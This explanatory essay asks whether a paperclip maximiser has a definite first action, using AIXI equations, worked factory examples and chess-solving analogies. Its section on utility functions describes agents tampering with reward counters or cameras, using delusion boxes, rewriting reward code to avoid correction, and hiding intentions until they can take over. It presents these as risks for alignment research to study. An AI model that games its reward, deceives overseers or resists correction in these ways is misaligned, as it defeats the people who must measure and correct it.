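# Does a Paperclip Maximiser Have a Definite First Action?

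## What is a paperclip maximiser, and why ask what it would do first?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The thought experiment dates from the early 2000s, and writers on AI risk still use it as their standard example of a machine that is very good at pursuing a goal no person would share.

Two people have a claim to the paperclip example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, mentioned an intelligence devoted to making paperclips on 11 March 2003, on the mailing list of a group of futurists called the Extropians. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, used the example in a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. He must have written the paper some time before, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial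 Intelligence a Threat?*, credits Bostrom. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky believes he wrote a still earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

The paperclip maximiser is a minor example in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which lists ways in which a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from earlier technologies. One difference is that it need not have humanlike motives. It might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or its sole goal might be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom later describes how such a machine could arise by accident. Well-meaning programmers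 make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. The machine need not be malicious or stupid for this to happen. According to Chen, Bostrom wanted people to stop picturing such machines as particularly clever maths nerds.

The general claim behind the example later became known as the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, which could be to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

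Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different lesson. In Bostrom's accident, people give the machine the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's version, they aim at some other goal, but the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside and happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. This is why the Alignment Forum's title refers to "squiggles". How a machine came to have a goal makes no difference to what it would do first to pursue it. The thought experiment has been discussed alongside formal theory from the start. In the same 2003 thread, Yudkowsky gave AIXI-tl, a resource-limited version of computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent AIXI, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective and hostile without being conscious.

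### What it maximises

The usual definition of a paperclip maximiser is more precise than the popular image. Arbital, a site that Yudkowsky helped set up to explain mathematics and AI alignment, describes an agent with a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is for the agent. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* makes that number proportional to "the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each paperclip lasts", added up over the lifetime of the universe. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, uses the same wording.

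The unit is therefore the clip-second. A million paperclips that last one second each are worth the same as one paperclip that lasts about eleven and a half days. Looser versions count other things. The goal of Bostrom's 2003 machine is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, while the goal of his 2012 one is to maximise the total number in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that its actions could ever reach. These goals can favour different actions. For example, melting down a paperclip and making it again could raise the number of paperclips made, but would slightly reduce the total clip-seconds.

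Proportionality has a consequence of its own: the billionth paperclip counts for exactly as much as the first. The agent never has enough, and it has no taste for playing safe. To see how it handles risk one needs expected utility, the average of the utilities an action could lead to, weighted by the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent runs a small factory and all its paperclips last equally long, so that counting them will do. If it runs the machine as usual today, it gets 100 paperclips for certain. If it tries an untested setting, it thinks there is a 30% chance of 1,000 paperclips and a 70% chance of a jam and none at all. The untested setting has an expected value of

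0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 300 paperclips,

and 300 beats 100, so the agent tries it, even though it will most likely end the day with nothing.

Arbital allows the agent to be bounded, with limited powers of calculation. Its core requirement is only that, when the agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. This is sensibly realistic, but it does not specify which actions the agent evaluates. Two bounded maximisers with the same goal and the same beliefs could start differently because one of them never considered the untested setting. The idealised agent, by contrast, compares everything it could do.

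### Why the first action

The reader needs four more terms to understand the title question, and the factory example can illustrate all of them.

A history is the sequence of actions the agent has sent and observations it has received so far. Before the first action, it is empty. A policy is a complete plan that specifies an action after every possible history, including, for example, what to do if a machine jams and what to do if it jams again after the repair. Game theorists use "strategy" to mean much the same thing. In the chess-like games of *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026), a strategy specifies a choice after every history the players can see. The agent's first action is the one its policy specifies for the empty history.

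The horizon is the number of future steps whose results the agent counts. Suppose the machine makes 100 paperclips a day, and a rebuild would stop it for two days and then raise its output to 150 a day. Over five days, the agent gets 500 paperclips by leaving the machine alone and 450 by rebuilding it. Over ten days, it gets 1,000 by leaving it alone and 1,200 by rebuilding. The two options tie at six days, so with the same goal and beliefs, the agent leaves the machine alone on the first day if its horizon is shorter than that and starts rebuilding if it is longer. Choosing a single action requires comparing whole policies, because rebuilding is worth something only if the agent goes on to run the rebuilt machine.

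The last part is the prior, the probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses about its world before it has observed anything. After a month of trials, the agent could estimate the chance of success, 30% in the sum above, from the record of jams. On the first morning there is no record, so the figure has to come from the prior. The agent would choose the untested setting only if its prior put the chance of success above 10%. At 5%, the setting would have been worth 50 paperclips and the agent would have left it alone.

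The first action is a good test of the idea because it is the smallest concrete thing the description should yield. Arbital's definition begins with an agent that outputs an action, so anyone who takes the definition to be complete should be able to say, at least in principle, which action comes out. Later behaviour is a weaker test, because a defender of the description can attribute any gap in it to what the agent has learned since. At the start the agent has learned nothing, unless its makers give it data beforehand (a library, say, or a year of factory logs), in which case its beliefs when they switch it on are its prior updated on that data.

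The test is also stricter than it looks, because an action in the formal models is one signal on an output channel, such as a pulse to a motor or a character on a screen. "Take over the steel industry" summarises an enormous number of actions without specifying the first, and Bostrom's picture of a planet covered in factories describes only where the process ends up.

### Three things the question can mean

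Whether the agent has a definite first action can mean up to three things. The action is *determinate* if one best action exists, *computable* if a machine could find it, and *foreseeable* if people could say in advance what it is. People discussing the paperclip maximiser easily confuse these properties. Chess is a good example of how an action can have some of them but not others.

In chess, White has twenty legal first moves. The game involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the drawing rules force every game to end. So in principle one can start from the finished games and work backwards to the starting position, marking each position as a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. The logician Ernst Zermelo concluded in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Each of the twenty first moves therefore has a definite value,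 and at least one of them is best, though several may be equally good. For example, if perfect play leads to a draw, a number of opening moves may preserve it, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

People can prove a surprising amount about perfect play in chess without knowing what it is. Seven shows that the rule declaring a draw when positions repeat has no effect on the value of chess, because a player who can force a win can do it without any position occurring twice. The argument holds whatever that value is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a neater example, in which players are allowed to pass. White can then always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, with no winning move either. This proof gives almost no information about which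 move White should play.

In 1950 Shannon described the backward procedure for finding the move and calculated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to make its first move. A proof might take far less time, since showing that one side can force a win doesn't require examining every line, but no one has produced such a proof. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) gives the usual grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone knows the value of the starting position, weakly solved when someone also knows a strategy that achieves it from there, and strongly solved when someone knows the best play from every legal position. A weak solution would be enough to give White a first move. According to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), checkers has had a weak solution since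 2007 and Othello since 2023.

Chess has none of the three. In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that chess "will be fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, grants that only a few moves in any position are serious candidates and that chess programs rely on this, but objects that a game is "solved" only when its result under perfect play has been determined mathematically. Even programs that beat every human still cannot prove that their opening move is a best one.

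Seven has a toy game which shows that a move can be best even if the player's calculation fails to establish it. A player chooses between Safe, which is worth 0, and Risky, after which the opponent picks one of several replies. Every reply but the last gives the player +1, and the last gives −1. A competent opponent will pick the last, so Safe is the best move. But suppose there are ten replies, and the player checks them in order but only has time for nine. The calculation then ends with nine results in favour of Risky and none against, although Safe is still the best move.

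Sometimes the calculation does get finished. In losing chess, a variant in which players must capture when they can and try to get rid of all their pieces, a computer search has proved that White wins by moving the king's pawn forward one square, so the question of what White should do first has a known answer. The project's page, *Losing Chess*, describes a year or so wasted on false leads before a last stage that took only a few hours on 128 processor cores.

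In ordinary chess, a best first move is hard to find only because the game is so large. A program that would find one is easy to describe, and it would finish if given enough time. It is unclear whether even this is true of a paperclip maximiser, so the comparison with chess may be misleading.

Predicting a player's move is different from knowing the player's goal or the best move. In the ninth game of the 2026 world championship match, the champion, Gukesh D, was two points behind Javokhir Sindarov as the end of the match approached. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) reports that he chose the Modern Defense, in which Black lets White occupy the centre and attacks it later. A novice who knew the score could have guessed that Gukesh would play for a win, but would have needed luck to name the opening. Knowing the best move would not have helped much either, because champions do not always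 find it. Both players made mistakes in that game, which ended in a draw.

A well-prepared rival may predict what a champion like Gukesh will play from his habits and favourite openings, without knowing which move is objectively best. The idealised paperclip maximiser has only its goal, its beliefs and its options, so predicting its exact first action requires finding the best one, either by calculation or by a shortcut like Shannon's. Predicting roughly what kind of thing it will do is easier. Bostrom argues that a bizarre goal does not make an agent unpredictable, partly because agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, a claim he calls instrumental convergence.

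Chess is guaranteed to have a best first move because its rules list the legal moves, fix the starting position and determine who has won. The one-line description of a paperclip maximiser leaves open what signals the agent can send, what situation it starts in, and whether a bent piece of wire counts as a paperclip. The blogger Alexander Kruel has complained that a goal this underspecified does not yet determine any action.

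## What has to be specified before there is a best first action?

Anyone who wants to work out a paperclip maximiser's first action has to specify six things besides its goal: the actions it can send, the observations it can receive, its prior, its horizon or discounting (giving results less weight the later they come), any data it has before the start, and a rule for choosing between equally good actions. The rules of chess settle nearly all of this for a chess player, but whoever describes a paperclip maximiser has to specify it themselves.

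AIXI is the best-known attempt to write a specification that would work in any world. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treats the principle of maximising expected utility as only a partial specification and offers AIXI as a complete one.

### The AIXI equation

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a reward, which is just a number. If the agent will run for $m$ cycles, its action in cycle $k$ is

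$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a hypothesis about the world. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. When $U$ runs $q$ with the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ as input, it prints the observations and rewards the agent would receive if $q$ were the true world. The last sum covers only the programs that print exactly the sequence under consideration. $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, so the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, and a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1,024 as much. The agent uses the sum of these weights as a probability, which measures how strongly it expects that sequence if it takes those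 actions.

The bracket $(r_k + \cdots + r_m)$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Each $\sum$ to its left averages over what the environment may return in one cycle, and each $\max$ picks the action with the highest average. The two alternate because the agent will already know the first observation when it chooses the second action. This is the backward procedure for chess, with an average in place of the opponent's reply. The $\arg\max$ at the front gives the action rather than its value.

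For the first action, $k = 1$ and the history is empty, so every program counts. After that, the agent learns by dropping each program whose output conflicts with what it has seen.

The equation describes an agent that maximises reward. A paperclip maximiser needs a utility function about paperclips in place of the reward in the bracket. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this kind of substitution for utility functions in general. The environment then returns only observations, and the agent maximises expected utility, but the utility function has to meet a continuity condition to guarantee that a best policy exists.

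According to Hutter, a finite set of actions and perceptions, a reasonable $U$ and a large finite lifetime $m$ define AIXI's actions "completely and uniquely". "Completely" is right because finitely many actions, perceptions and cycles allow only finitely many ways to behave. Each has one expected total, so at least one has the highest total. "Uniquely" is slightly too strong, because two actions can share the highest total. In a footnote to an earlier paper, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter suggests breaking ties by dictionary order.

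### How big is one action?

In the 2003 paper, the agent and the environment are two machines joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes on one tape, and the environment reads it and responds on the other. An action is whatever the agent writes in one cycle, and the first action is what it writes when both tapes are blank.

The designer decides how much the agent does in one cycle. Suppose the agent works at a text terminal that takes one character at a time, and its best plan begins with typing ORDER STEEL. Its first action is then to type the letter O, which is also the first letter of OPEN THE VALVE, so someone who predicted that action correctly would know almost nothing about the plan.

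At the other extreme, Hutter imagines an agent that sees through a video camera and acts by putting an image on a monitor. He suggests using all strings of 65,536 bits as a suitably simple set of messages. The number of possible first actions would then be 19,729 digits long, compared with twenty first moves for White in chess. Hutter doesn't expect any useful output until the number of cycles passes the typical length of a message, roughly 65,000 on his figures, so a first action can be definite and still look like noise.

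Hutter also expects no bias from the choice of messages, as long as the set is simple enough. That may be true of an agent's performance over a long life, but it can't be true of the first action, since an agent that can only type letters and one that can only send images have no possible first action in common.

### A factory with two buttons

In a very small example factory, the agent starts with one press and has two buttons. PRESS makes one clip for each press the agent owns. BUILD makes no clips but doubles the number of presses. The table shows what each part of the equation stands for in this example.

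| Part | Its place in the AIXI equation | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | the values $a_1$ can take | PRESS and BUILD |
| Observations | the values $o_1$ can take | whether BUILD worked |
| Prior | $U$ and the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | the probability $p$ that BUILD works |
| Utility function | the bracket $(r_1 + \cdots + r_m)$ | the number of clips made |
| Horizon or discounting | $m$, and any weights on later rewards | one to four steps, at first without discounting |
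| Data before the start | cycles already in the history | none |
| Rule for ties | which action $\arg\max$ gives | dictionary order |

First, suppose BUILD always works. With one step left, PRESS makes one clip and BUILD makes none, so the agent presses. With two steps, pressing twice makes two clips, and so does building and then pressing. With three steps, there are eight possible plans. The best that start with PRESS make three clips, and the best that start with BUILD make four, so the agent builds.

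The plans BUILD, PRESS, PRESS and BUILD, BUILD, PRESS both reach four clips. Both start with BUILD, so the agent has one best first action even though the two plans tie for best.

The tie at two steps is a case for the last row of the table. Dictionary order puts BUILD before PRESS, so the agent builds. If the engineer who labelled the buttons had written UPGRADE instead of BUILD, the same agent in the same factory would have pressed. (In AIXI itself even noticing a tie is hard, because the values can only be approximated.)

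Now suppose the agent isn't sure about BUILD. Either it always works or it never does, the agent gives the first possibility probability $p$, and it sees the result as soon as it tries. With three steps, the agent can start with BUILD. If BUILD works, it has two presses and two steps left, and it makes four clips. If BUILD fails, it presses twice and makes two. The expected number is

$$4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p.$$

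Starting with PRESS makes one clip and leaves two steps. Pressing twice more makes two more clips for certain, while trying BUILD at that point makes an expected $1 + p$, which is never more than two. So starting with PRESS is worth 3 clips, and the best first action changes at $p = 1/2$. With the same goal, machinery and horizon, the agent builds first at $p = 0.6$, where starting with BUILD is worth 3.2 clips, and presses first at $p = 0.4$, where starting with BUILD is worth 2.8.

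In AIXI, the choice of $U$ has the same role as $p$ here, because it determines which hypotheses have short programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites work in which a badly chosen prior keeps AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. Before that work, in 2003, Hutter thought the choice of $U$ mattered only slightly.

What the agent can observe after its first action can also affect which action it takes first, though this is less obvious. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 and the agent has a fourth step. If BUILD works, the agent can go on to make eight clips. If it fails, the agent presses three times. BUILD is then worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 clips, against 4 for PRESS, so the agent builds. Without the sensor, the agent never learns whether BUILD worked, so it has to commit to a plan in advance. The best plan that starts with BUILD (build once, then press three times)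 is worth only 3.9 clips, so the agent presses instead.

The best first action can depend on the utility function even when every candidate function is recognisably about paperclips. In the factory example so far, utility is the number of clips made. In Arbital's definition, it also depends on how long each clip lasts. If each clip scores one point for every step in which it exists, including the step in which the agent makes it, then pressing three times in the three-step case with the reliable BUILD scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Building and then pressing twice also scores 4 + 2 = 6, so BUILD, which was clearly better when only the number of clips counted, now ties with PRESS.

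### How far ahead, and starting from what?

Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model. His example is an agent that plays repeated games of chess and gets a reward only when it wins one. If it looks only one move ahead, it plays terribly, because unless it can win immediately, every legal move has an expected reward of zero and the tie-breaking rule determines its move.

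He was unsure whether the horizon would turn out to be a minor matter, so long as it was long enough, or a central problem for any agent that plans. The factory with a reliable BUILD gives some support to the first view. For every horizon of three steps or more, BUILD is the best first action, and it makes no difference whether the agent has three steps or three million. (With no horizon at all there is trouble, because the agent always has a reason to put off pressing.)

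Not every sensible-looking choice leads to the same first action, however. Hutter also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarked that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. In its first step, such an agent looks one step ahead, so it would press.

Discounting is the usual alternative to a fixed cut-off. Geometric discounting gives each step's results a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous step's, which makes sense if the agent has a constant chance of surviving each step. In the three-step factory with a reliable BUILD, if the fraction is 0.7, building scores 2.38 and pressing scores 2.19, so the agent builds. At 0.6, building scores 1.92 and pressing scores 1.96, so it presses. The two tie at about 0.618.

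"AIXI" therefore names a family of agents. The 2012 equation has a fixed lifetime, while *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses geometric discounting. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list a horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions, along with computable environments and the prior that favours simple ones. They point out that tasks without an end have no unique best trade-off between early and late rewards until someone chooses how to weigh them.

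Data the agent has before the start can override its prior. In the uncertain factory, BUILD either always works or never does, so a log entry recording that it worked once raises $p$ to 1. With three steps, an agent with $p = 0.4$ would press if it had not read the log, but builds after reading it.

Hutter argued that designers needn't build such knowledge in, because they can present it in any format during the first few cycles. That is enough for most purposes, but it comes too late for the first action. In his set-up the agent acts before the environment replies, so an AIXI that receives an entire library in cycle 1 has already acted once without it. To affect that action, designers would have to enter the library as cycles that have already happened, or change the prior. Otherwise the agent's first informed action, which people would naturally call its first action, is actually its second.

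What an agent knows at the start makes a large difference in practice. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, and thought it would run out of battery unless a teacher guided it at first. To set about taking over the steel industry, a paperclip maximiser would already have to know what steel is.

### Could it just wait?

In 2012 Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, argued against donating to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which was by then working on AI risk. His post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, objected that an instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't define how quickly or how economically the machine should do it. He argued that the machine could meet the goal in infinitely many ways, all of them rational, and that taking over the universe is only one. He asked, "Why not just wait for paperclips to arise due to random fluctuations",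 and added that this wouldn't be irrational.

He is right that someone has to state the time and the scope. "As many paperclips as possible" could mean the clips that exist tonight, all the clips that ever exist, or the largest number that exist at any one moment. If the goal were only for a great many clips to exist at some time, and the agent had forever, it could wait a thousand years and still achieve the goal just as well. Arbital's definition removes this ambiguity by counting clip-seconds over the lifetime of the universe.

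Once the definition includes time and scope, waiting gets a score like any other action. Suppose the three-step factory with a reliable BUILD has a third button, WAIT, and random fluctuations produce a small average number of clips, $\varepsilon$, in every step. These clips don't depend on what the agent does, so they add $3\varepsilon$ to the score of every plan. The best plan that starts with BUILD scores $4 + 3\varepsilon$, while the best plan that starts with WAIT scores $2 + 3\varepsilon$ because it leaves only two steps for work. Waiting first therefore scores two clips lower, however large $\varepsilon$ is.

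A maximiser takes whichever of the countless ways to get paperclips has the highest expected score. This also gives it a reason to favour speed and economy, which Kruel thought programmers would have to add separately. On Arbital's measure, finishing a clip a day earlier adds 86,400 clip-seconds, provided the clip lasts until the same date. The agent also can't make clips from wire it wastes. With three steps, the agent in the factory builds before it presses, though nobody told it to invest.

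The goal alone doesn't rule out waiting, though. An agent might do best to wait if its prior made it nearly certain that touching the buttons would wreck the press and that a mechanic would arrive tomorrow to fix the fault. Waiting would then be its definite first action rather than one of many permitted ones. Kruel's argument shows that three words of English don't determine an action, but it leaves open whether a complete specification would.

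He also remarks in passing that even making paperclips is a much more complex goal than computing as many digits of pi as possible, and this is harder to answer. Digits of pi are symbols that a program can check and count, but a paperclip is an object in the world, and the agent receives only a string of observations from the world.

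## Can "the number of paperclips" be written as a utility function?

Nobody has written a utility function that counts paperclips correctly in every world the agent might be in, though it is easy to write one that gives the agent a definite first action. AIXI works with actions, observations and programs, none of which come with the paperclips labelled. Researchers have tried basing the count on a reward signal, the agent's history, the program that runs the world, or a model of the world that the agent learns.

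### Paying the agent by the clip

The simplest way to aim standard AIXI at paperclips is to attach a counter to the factory and send its reading to the agent as the reward. The agent then maximises the reading, which it can raise either by making clips or by interfering with the counter.

Suppose the factory has two buttons. PRESS makes one clip and raises the counter by one. TAMPER makes no clips but jams the counter at 9. The reward in each step is whatever the counter shows. Over three steps, pressing every time earns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while tampering first earns 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. The agent's definite first action is TAMPER, and after that it has no reason to make clips.

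This is wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success without bringing about what it should measure. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the name comes from rats that neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

In this factory the agent knows what TAMPER does. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find out for itself. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. For a paperclip maximiser, the box would be a perfect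 clip counter.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box and that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will find that the reward equals the number the camera sees. From then on, the best plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible.

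The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. Its prior does not make the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test them cheaply.
5. Some course of action would give it lasting control of the camera's input.
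6. It would beat people who tried to stop it.

Cohen and Hutter set out the last assumption in a short article for The Decoder. They conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth, because it could always use more to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

Assumption 3 depends on the agent's situation, and Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game, so the program would never test the second. An agent that runs a factory already has to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity for it. Assumption 2 can fail too, since Cohen has designed an agent that violates it.

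AIXI maximises reward by definition. Some critics object that a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward, which is an important objection for trained systems but does not apply to AIXI.

Making the counter tamper-proof would not be enough, because the agent could tamper with any later stage of the process. *Advanced Artificial Agents* discusses tampering with the camera, while *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses tampering with the program that turns information about the world into a reward. In a hypothetical case from the second paper, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds finds that it can get more reward by rewriting that program and avoiding correction.

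Tampering need not come first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expected people to shut it down for tampering would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. Its first action could therefore be the same as that of an agent that really cared about paperclips.

### Scoring the whole history

In 2012 Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, worked on replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function. To show what can go wrong with rewards, she gave the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever Bob pushes a button. The agent can get him to push it by furthering his goals, but it can also get the reward by threatening him, deceiving him or getting someone else to take his place.

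Her replacement is a utility function on the whole history, $u(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m)$. The history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so $u$ can give a low score to any history in which the agent pressed TAMPER, whatever the counter showed afterwards.

Heinisch called specifying a utility function strictly harder than specifying rewards. A designer can always turn a reward scheme into a utility function by adding up the rewards in the history, but must know the whole utility function $u$ in advance, because the agent needs it to choose its first action. With rewards, Bob can wait until he sees what the agent has done before deciding whether to push the button.

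The history still contains only what the agent did and what it saw. If a designer penalises TAMPER but forgets that a magnet would also jam the counter, the agent has a reason to fetch a magnet.

### Counting clips the agent never sees

Alex Mennen replied to Heinisch later in 2012 with a different proposal. In AIXI, the program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in a possible world, including what the agent never observes. Mennen therefore applied the utility function to those two things:

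$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the AIXI equation. The utility function $u$ is now inside the last sum, so the agent scores each possible world separately, and two programs that print the same observations can get different scores.

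This can change the first action. Suppose the agent acts only once and can choose PRESS or SHIP. PRESS makes one clip, which the counter registers. SHIP sends the wire to a distant plant that never reports back, so the agent sees the same thing whatever the plant does. In programs with 80% of the total weight, the plant turns the wire into two clips, and in the rest it has closed down. An agent rewarded by the counter presses, because shipping earns it nothing. Mennen's agent ships, because it expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 clips from shipping and only one from pressing.

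In a second post, Heinisch showed that the two kinds of utility function have equal expressive power, meaning that any choices an agent would make with one kind, it could also make with the other. To turn a function on histories into a function on programs, score each program by the history it prints. To go the other way, give each history $h$ the weighted average of the scores of the programs that print it:

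$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ prints } h} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q \text{ prints } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

In the example, the history "SHIP, then silence" gets 1.6, so an agent that scores histories also ships. Unobserved clips can therefore count in either version. But the designer can only get 1.6 by counting the clips in each program, so Mennen's version is more natural to write down. It can also be easier to approximate, because converting a function on programs into one on histories involves the denominator, which no machine can compute exactly.

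### Would it fool itself?

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised wireheading as a *delusion box*, a device that alters the agent's observations before they reach it. They argued that an agent would choose to use the box if it wanted rewards, wanted to reach a goal defined by its observations, or wanted to predict its observations correctly.

Hibbard summarises their argument for rewards. Let the reward lie between 0 and 1, let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $rp + (1 - p)$. Using it is therefore certain to be better if

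$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.6, the agent must be about 71% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau's argument relies on the agent exploring its world until $p$ is close to 1, so it is about what the agent eventually does. An agent with a sceptical prior might do something else first.

Heinisch argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build a delusion box. Her proof considers an action, available only in the agent's last step, that builds the box in some possible worlds and does something else in others. She assumes that the designers have identified all the programs in which the action builds a box and have given that outcome no utility. The agent then takes the action only if it produces some utility in the other worlds.

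This is valid, but most of the difficulty is in identifying the programs. Heinisch made the same complaint about Mennen's proposal. She thought it would solve wireheading only if someone could specify which worlds contain delusion boxes. Mennen didn't think this was a serious obstacle. If $u$ counts the actual clips in each program, a box that shows the agent pictures of clips doesn't raise the count, so the designers don't need a special penalty for it. Mennen seems to be right, but only if $u$ distinguishes clips from pictures of clips in every program.

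### Learning about the world first

Hibbard's proposal is closer to how people handle the problem. He says he is confident that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. He has built a mental model of the house from past observations, and he cares about the dogs in that model. A film on television changes what he sees without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

His agent likewise works in two steps. It first finds the single most probable model of its world, given its history, and then computes utility from the states of that model. If $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that model $q$ would produce history $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of $q$, the agent uses

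$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_q \, P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q).$$

There is a problem with this before the first action, when the history is empty. Every model fits an empty history perfectly, so the agent would pick the one with the highest prior. Under Hibbard's weighting, that is the shortest program, which is unlikely to contain a factory or a paperclip.

Hibbard avoids the problem by giving the agent a temporary utility function that rewards it for learning about its world. The agent switches to its permanent utility function at some later step $M$. A paperclip maximiser built this way would therefore not choose its first action for the sake of paperclips, unless its designers had already given it a model of its world.

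When the agent switches, it has to find paperclips in a model that its designers have never seen. Hibbard suggests giving it specifications to match against the model, such as written descriptions, images or tables of numbers. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard accepts that this can't work in an arbitrary world, but expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. He shows that such agents avoid deluding themselves in two simple worked examples, but doesn't prove it in general.

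### Any utility function you like

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the most general version so far, with a rigorous foundation for the kind of function Heinisch proposed. It relies on a continuity condition, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total. Like Heinisch, Cole Wyeth and Hutter leave the choice of function to the designer.

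They also found something else that the designer has to specify. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing observations at some point, which one can interpret as the agent's death. The utility function then needs a value for a history that ends early. (Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing observations as ignorance about what comes next.)

In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at every step and gets that number as its reward, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1, while always choosing 2 is worth 2/3, because a history that has ended earns nothing more.

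Now suppose the rewards are clips, and that the factory keeps making one clip per step without the agent after the history ends. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent should choose 2 first. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to assume that production stops when its history ends, so assigning zero reward to every later step would give it the wrong first action.

### What counts as a paperclip in a program?

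In 2012, before Heinisch and Mennen made their proposals, Yudkowsky wrote that one could get AIXI to optimise any feature of its sense data, but not a feature of the outside world. AIXI's programs only have to print the right observations. One program might represent the world with atoms, another with quantum fields, and a third in some way that no person would recognise. Even if all of them contain paperclips, nobody has a general rule for finding the paperclips.

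He proposed a simpler test using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. The task is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make gliders without being told in advance that its world is a grid.

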